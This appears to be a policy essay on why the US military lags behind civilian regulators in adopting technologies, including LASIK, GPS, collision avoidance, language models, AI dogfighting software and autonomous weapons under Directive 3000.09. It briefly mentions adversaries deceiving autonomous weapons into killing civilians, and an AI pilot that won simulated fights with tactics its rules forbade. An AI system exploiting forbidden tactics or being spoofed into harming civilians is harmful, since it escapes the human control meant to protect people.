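Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 did not cancel Directive 3000.09, but the President's June memorandum told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and then review it every year. The White House wants the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the week of the deadline, still described the update as forthcoming, and no revised text seems to have become public since.

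Gallego (2026), a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona to Hegseth, warns that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire. It also warns that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, to make the ally close its bases or airspace to American forces. Testers could look for this kind of attack, but only if they treat a weapon's effect on allies as part of its performance.

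The directive's 2023 text does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, and "human judgment" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when and where to use a weapon. An officer who studies the area before launching the tank-hunting drone could satisfy the rule without seeing the tank it hits.

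Supporters of autonomous weapons make an argument much like Waymo's. In a 2018 paper, the U.S. government claimed that automatic targeting could strike more accurately and with less danger to civilians. If that is right, as is plausible for some weapons, a slow review leads to avoidable deaths, just as slow approval of safer trucks would. But no autonomous weapon has a public record comparable to Waymo's figures, which anyone can read and dispute.

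Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must now tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, would write the review into law. Weapons would have to let operators intervene, keep records of how they selected targets, and work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

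The Senate text would make the review a legal requirement that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. The board could presumably waive parts of the current directive, which is only Pentagon policy. The text would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking these weapons, but the Pentagon asked Congress the same year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to do the testing.

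### Autonomous combat aircraft

The Pentagon has been more open about its experiments with AI pilots than about its weapons reviews. In August 2020 DARPA held simulated dogfights in which a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing. The program had learned by trial and error in a huge number of simulated fights. It won largely with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision. It also had its opponent's exact position at all times, which real pilots never have.

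DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could have switched the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say who won.

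The team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Even 21 flawless flights with a single version would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight, and this software kept changing. The program showed that engineers can alter such software quickly without losing an aircraft as long as safety pilots are aboard, but it could not show that the software was safe to fly without them.

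The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The two competing prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. With no pilot aboard, a crash on an empty range kills nobody. But Air Force officials expected each jet to cost roughly $25 million to $30 million, and a loss that large counts as catastrophic in the military's hazard matrix, so the service can't treat the aircraft as disposable in its safety assessments.

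Air Force leaders have said that people will decide when these aircraft use their weapons. If so, the aircraft are semi-autonomous and do not need the senior review, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets. An enemy will try to jam the link between the pilot and the uncrewed jet, and a commander may then want the jet to keep fighting. A setting that let it do so would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive, and it would need both senior approvals.

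The public cannot find out whether the aircraft has such a setting. The Air Force has announced first flights and named its suppliers, but it has not published how often the software misidentifies a target or how it behaves when the link fails. To show that the jets pick a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without a mistake. Nearly all of those would have to be simulated, and the simulated enemy would have to be as deceptive as a real one.

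## How long each case took, and the explanations for the delay

The lags run from 22 years, for ground-proximity warning on military transports, to minus eight years, for freeze-dried plasma, which the military accepted before civilian regulators did. For the two warning systems, the lag is measured from the year the FAA required them to the year the military planned to fit them across its transports, because no service ever forbade warning equipment. No regulator approved language models or driverless vehicles, so their lags start at public release.

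| Case | Civilian approval | Military acceptance | Lag in years | What the military tested in between | New hazard found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRK, Air Force | October 1995 | August 2000 | 5 | Night vision, altitude | One of 30 early Navy patients saw badly at night |
| LASIK, Air Force | July 1998 | 2007, or 2004 with limits | 9 or 6 | Ejection, altitude | No |
| LASIK, Navy | July 1998 | After March 2010 | Over 11 | Faint-contrast vision, flap-cutting tools, a trial in aviators | Yes, lasting loss of contrast with the older technique |
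| GPS in shared airspace | December 1992 | By October 2005 | Up to 13 | Encrypted-signal modes | No |
| Civil GPS receivers in combat | December 1992 | By waiver only | Undefined | Little, since the threat was known | Yes, jamming and spoofing |
| Plain autopilots | After military use | By the Second World War | Negative | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ground-proximity warning | 1974 | 1996 | 22 | No long trial | No |
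| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | 1989 | 1996, with fitting until 2009 | 7 to 20 | No long trial | No |
| Lakota helicopter | Before 2006 | April 2007 | Under 1 from purchase | Three-week operational test | Yes, heat and a cramped cabin |
| Firefly trainer | December 1993 | July 1994 | Under 1 | Operational test, still running | Yes, engine stoppages |
| Modafinil, Air Force | December 1998 | December 2003 | 5 | Sleepless pilots in simulators | Yes, nausea and dizziness at higher doses |
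| Freeze-dried plasma | July 2026 | July 2018 | −8 | Use on casualties | No, but FDA inspectors found factory faults |
| Language models | None (release November 2022) | December 2025 | 3 | Network security | No public results |
| Driverless trucks | None (taxis 2020, freight 2025) | None | Undefined, still growing | Convoys behind a crewed truck | No public results |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Weapon by weapon | Undefined | Secret | Unknown |

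Most of these cases stand out for a long delay or a bad outcome, and auditors seldom examine products that enter service without trouble. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and their average delay would not show how long acceptance usually takes. Comparing them is still useful because a good general explanation should hold in most of them.

It is uncertain when the Air Force accepted LASIK. Schilter-Lowe's article gives 2007, but a blog post, Christian Fighter Pilot's *Laser Eye Surgery Helping to Fulfill Pilot Dreams*, says that the service allowed aviators to have LASIK in 2004, with limits on which aircraft they could fly. A blog is weak evidence, but the U.S. Air Force's 2007 announcement lifted restrictions on altitude and high-performance aircraft, which suggests that some aviators already had permission.

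The GPS lag is also shorter, at about five and a half years, if it is measured from one working receiver to another. The FAA approved the first GPS receiver for instrument approaches, made by Garmin, in February 1994, according to AOPA's *Early adapter* (2019). SpaceDaily's *Trimble's 12-Channel GPS Receiver FAA Certification* (1999) reported that Trimble announced the first standalone receiver for the encrypted signal with the same approval in September 1999.

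### Testing and waiting

Testing took up a small part of most of these delays. The Air Force's delay on LASIK lasted about 106 months. *LASIK available for airmen* (Searles, 2003) reports that in October 2003 the Air Force opened the operation to airmen who did not fly but still barred aviators, because the corneal flap might not be stable. Two animal experiments addressed that concern, and the rabbits in one of them needed only a month to heal. If each experiment took a year from planning to publication, which is a guess, the two don't account for more than 80 months of the delay.

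In Healio's *Navy investigators 'cautiously' allowing IntraLase LASIK for aviators* (2007), Schallhorn says the flap was not the reason the Navy held back. A Navy study had found that the conventional versions of PRK and LASIK both slightly reduced patients' ability to see faint contrasts. Only the PRK patients recovered within six months. So part of the Navy's delay was a worthwhile wait for a better operation, which came with femtosecond lasers and corrections based on a detailed map of each eye.

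The length of the trial that followed is harder to defend. The first aviator had the new operation in about November 2006. Tanzer reported on 30 aviators in mid-2008, and Healio reported 175 by March 2010, when aviators still could not have LASIK outside the trial. Nearsighted patients' vision settled within two weeks, so enrolling people took up most of those 40 months.

The longest gap for PRK was between the Navy's first results, published in 1996, and the first operations on aviators in 2000. The Navy studied other patients in those years, but nobody was collecting evidence from pilots. For at least two of the five years modafinil took, the Air Force allowed no stimulants at all. The F-117 trial needed each pilot for only three to five days.

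According to Kane and Chaudhry, an ordinary security authorization for a language model takes 12 to 18 months. That leaves 18 to 24 of the 36 months that neither the authorization nor any public accuracy test accounts for. The two warning systems had no long trial, so nearly all of their delay was waiting. In both aircraft cases, the military did not wait at all.

### Do extra hazards explain the delay?

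The most defensible reason for a lag is that military use is more dangerous. GAO accepted this reason in the case of the wire insulation that the Navy removed and the FAA left in place. The Navy's concern came partly from gunfire tests, which showed in 1986 that bullets fired into an aircraft could cut the wires, set off arcing and trip circuit breakers, a risk that airlines had no reason to worry about.

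If extra hazards caused the delays, the longest delays should be for products whose military use differs most from civilian use, and testers should usually have found problems. Some cases fit this pattern. Combat receivers face jamming, and the Navy's finding about faint contrast matters far more to a pilot landing on a ship at night than to an office worker.

The largest lags do not fit this explanation. A troop transport in civil airspace can hit a mountain or another aircraft just as an airliner can, yet the military services took 22 years to plan ground-proximity warning for all their passenger transports. The Lakota and the Firefly both had hazards not found in civil certification, but both lags were under a year. In these cases the size of the hazard determined whether a test was worth running, but had little to do with how long the delay lasted.

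According to Tanzer, NASA had approved LASIK for astronauts by June 2008. Astronauts also work in a harsh environment and cannot easily visit an eye clinic, yet the Navy limited the operation to its trial for at least 21 more months.

Rare medical harm can also be unrelated to flying, in which case ejection-seat and altitude-chamber tests would not reveal it. *Permanent Grounding of a USAF Pilot Following Photorefractive Keratectomy* describes the first Air Force pilot to permanently lose flying status after laser surgery on the cornea. It attributes the damage to steroid treatment, which raised the pressure in the eye and probably injured the optic nerve.

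### Nobody owns or pays for the test

Civil regulators have staff and budgets for examining products, but often nobody has the equivalent job of answering the military's additional questions. Inside GNSS's *GPS Receiver Specifications* describes the clearest example. In 2006, Pentagon policy made the Air Force responsible for certifying the performance and security of military GPS receivers but provided no money for the work, so certification lost out to other receiver projects in each annual budget.

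In 2010, the GPS control center changed the signal that the satellites broadcast, and one military receiver could not handle the change. Several weapon systems that used the receiver had trouble until engineers installed new software. The manufacturer had tested the receiver, but not across the full range of signals that the published specification allowed.

*Pentagon* (Modigliani, 2022), a paper for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes the same problem with buying. In its example, a commander sees a finished drone and wants it at once, but the Pentagon has no approved requirement for it, no budget line and no office to run the purchase. Writing the requirement traditionally takes two years. When the paper came out in February 2022, the best chance of funding was the budget for fiscal year 2024, which began 20 months later.

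If this is the main cause, delays should consist mostly of idle time and end when money arrives. TCAS fits this pattern very well, as does the F-16's automatic pull-up, which flew in 1998 but had no funded fielding plan until 2003. Language models fit in a different way. Their security review took place because an official is responsible for signing off on security, but the division responsible for accuracy was understaffed and no accuracy test was required.

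But a missing budget can also shorten a lag. The Firefly's program office had no money to extend the plane's operational test, and students started flying it anyway. When nobody pays for a test, the product may go unused for years or enter service untested, and the lack of money doesn't determine which. Naval LASIK doesn't fit the budget explanation either. The Navy had its own lasers, a research center in San Diego that ran more than 45 studies, and support from its leaders, but it took longer than the Air Force.

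### Blame for visible failures

Economists who study drug regulation have long argued that officials fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress passed a drug law in 1962, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained from the law. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's behavior to concern for its reputation.

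If this explanation holds for the military, officials should be slow to approve a technology when a failure could be traced to their approval, and quick when the people harmed by waiting can be identified. Modafinil and dried plasma are the pair of cases that best supports it, since the visible deaths would have come from using modafinil and from withholding plasma. The services were also more lenient with experienced aviators, whose loss they could see, than with applicants who had the same eyesight.

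The harm done by a ban can also go unnoticed because people hide their violations. In July 2000 a Navy doctor warned that aviators who had laser eye surgery privately, told nobody and got caught would lose their flying jobs, according to *Some Active Duty Troops Cleared for Laser Eye Surgery*. The rule gave pilots a motive to hide the operation from the flight surgeons who most needed to know about it.

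The FDA received the application for the first PRK laser in October 1993 and approved it in October 1995, according to the agency's *SVS Apex Excimer Laser System*. The Air Force then took more than twice as long to allow its aviators to have the operation.

The Firefly is the main counterexample. Officials who feared blame would have wanted a thorough test to point to, but these officials waived most of the testing. They may have expected to be blamed for a late program instead. But this kind of reasoning can explain almost anything, since it can attribute delay to fear of an accident and haste to fear of missing a deadline. It can be tested only when somebody can say beforehand which failure would hurt the official more. Hegseth's 30-day rule may be such a case, since it makes officials justify delay.

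### Fleets and rulebooks

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who assessed the June memorandum on AI, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that military innovations spread more slowly when they cost more per unit or require armed forces to reorganize more. If he is right, militaries should take a long time to adopt equipment that must be fitted to thousands of old vehicles, but a short time to adopt a pill, an operation or a web service.

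M-code strongly supports the explanation that refitting equipment takes time, since about 700 types of weapon system need it. Under an FAA rule of January 1989, large airliners had until December 30, 1991, to install TCAS, and the deadline later moved to 1993. A big fleet under a legal order therefore needed about five years. Some military schedules ran for twenty years, so installation can't explain about fifteen of them.

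Whether the Air Force was late in fitting TCAS depends on the type of aircraft. Passenger airlines had to have it early, but in April 2002 the FAA was still only proposing that cargo airlines fit it by the end of that year (Aviation Today, *Product Focus TCAS*, 2002). The Air Force put TCAS on the last of its operational C-5s, its largest cargo aircraft, on October 31, 2002 (Bunko, *C-5 fleet safer with anti-collision upgrade*, 2002). It was therefore late with the aircraft that carried passengers, but on time with its C-5s when compared with civilian freighters.

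Modafinil clearly doesn't fit the explanation that wiring and retraining cause the delay, because it needs neither and took as long as PRK. The Lakota doesn't fit either, since the Army bought a whole new fleet and had its first unit equipped within a year.

A regulator that wants to rewrite its rules can do so in a few years. Less than three years after issuing its GPS standard, the FAA (1995) proposed a revision that incorporated every exception it had granted in the meantime. Armed forces can move even faster. GAO noted that military commanders can ground a fleet at once, after weighing the effect on the mission, while the FAA often has to consult airlines first.

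### Resistance from the people who do the work

The classic story of military resistance is about naval gunnery. Around 1900 an American officer, William Sims, reported from Asia that British gunners were hitting far more targets by keeping their sights on the target as the ship rolled. The historian Elting Morison writes in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966) that officials in Washington ignored the reports, then tested the method on dry land, where the gun crew got no help from the movement of a ship, and declared it impossible. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home to take charge of target practice.

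Morison argued that a service organizes its ranks and habits around its existing weapons, so a new method threatens people's standing. If he was right, services would most resist technology that takes over a prized skill, and would put up little resistance to technology that makes the same skill easier to use.

Fighter pilots' wariness of an automatic pull-up fits the explanation that people in the military resist new technology. So does a general's decision to cut the money for TCAS, if the recollection on Code7700 is right. Most of the other cases do not fit. Pilots wanted laser surgery, and the Navy struggled to keep them away from civilian surgeons. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for the Air Force's experimental chatbot without being ordered to. Resistance may have delayed driverless trucks, but there seems to be no good evidence that truck drivers objected.

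### "Buy commercial already"

Modigliani's paper also makes the plainest case for the opposing claim, that the Pentagon should stop designing its own systems and buy what companies have already made. The idea dates back to at least 1997, when *Civil Certification of Avionics Modifications in Military Transport Category Aircraft* reported that new Pentagon purchasing directives were encouraging the use of civilian products, with GPS equipment for military transports as its example.

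Modigliani proposes that the Pentagon first buy or lease a few copies so that operational testers can try them in realistic exercises, then use one of the existing fast routes. The requirement in a commander's urgent request can be approved in about 31 working days, and the equipment should arrive within two years. Another law lets the services buy small quantities for experiments. The money would still have to come from another program, and starting anything new in the middle of a budget year usually requires approval from four congressional committees.

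The cases support this where military and civilian use are alike. If the services had bought collision-avoidance sets off the shelf in 1993, as the airlines did, a working set might well have saved the 33 people who died off Namibia. The French dried plasma is another example, since a foreign army had already tried it out. The Firefly is evidence against it. Officials chose that aircraft because it was an existing product that other air forces used, but they skipped the realistic trial that Modigliani keeps before the large order.

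Modigliani's own example is also an easier case than it appears, because the drone is an upgraded version of armed aircraft that the Pentagon had flown for years, and its users already understood the mission. No civil regulator had reviewed it or would do so. The hard cases are civilian products put to a use that their makers never studied.

### What shortened the delays

In *Refractive surgery in military personnel and first responders* (Lipner, 2016), Hofmeister says that Schallhorn and Butler, the two Navy doctors who started the eye surgery research, knew military operations firsthand, which led them to ask about faint contrasts, thin air and ejection as well as the eye chart. Tanzer adds that they won over the military community, which paid for the studies, by discussing glasses and contact lenses in the field.

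Scholars disagree about where such pressure comes from. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argues that armed forces seldom change much unless civilian leaders intervene. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives more credit to respected officers inside the service. The example of Schallhorn, a former Topgun instructor, fits Rosen's account better. The history of warning equipment fits Posen's better, since three Secretaries of Defense, Perry, Cohen and Rumsfeld, each gave an order that moved it forward.

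Perry and Cohen acted after fatal crashes. Accidents prompt quick decisions, but the equipment still has to be installed, and within six months the funding promised after the Dubrovnik crash had a shortfall. Accidents also lead militaries to correct only the fault that caused them. According to GAO, the Coast Guard was slower than the Navy to remove the suspect wire insulation, then stripped it from all its H-65 helicopters after fires and smoke in flight between 1993 and 1996. It finished in September 2001.

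Militaries accepted new technologies faster in wartime. Soldiers got commercial GPS receivers within months in 1990, and dried plasma reached special operations units while the law was still unsettled. In both cases, even an imperfect product was plainly better than the alternative. But a war may not include the hazard that matters, as the Gulf War did not include serious jamming.

Access to airspace, rather than safety, also pushed militaries to adopt civil equipment. By 2006 military fleets were hurrying to meet new civil rules on radios, transponders and navigation, because aircraft that fell short faced longer routes or exclusion from airspace (Walsh 2006, in *Military ATM*). The C-5s got TCAS under the same kind of traffic rules, and the command that ran them had set a deadline of 2003, according to Aviation Today's *Safer Flying in the Military* (2000). A longer route burns extra fuel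 on every flight, so it is harder to ignore than a collision risk, which may never lead to an accident during a commander's career.

Waivers tied to data collection did the most to both give people permission and produce evidence. In 2000 a naval aviator could keep flying after laser surgery only by enrolling in a study, so the pilots who most wanted the operation supplied the data that led to everyone else being allowed to have it. At the Navy's San Diego center, 15 of the studies ran under FDA exemptions that allow a device to be used outside its approval. The special operations units that carried French plasma worked under a similar arrangement.

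Such a waiver can also let a service postpone a decision. The Navy's LASIK trial had good results from its first 30 aviators in 2008, but two years later other pilots were still waiting for general permission. If no patient has had a particular complication, studying 330 patients instead of 175 lowers the upper bound on its rate only from 1.7% to 0.9%. If the Navy had set in advance a number of patients or a date at which it had to decide, it would still have had the evidence and would have shortened the wait.
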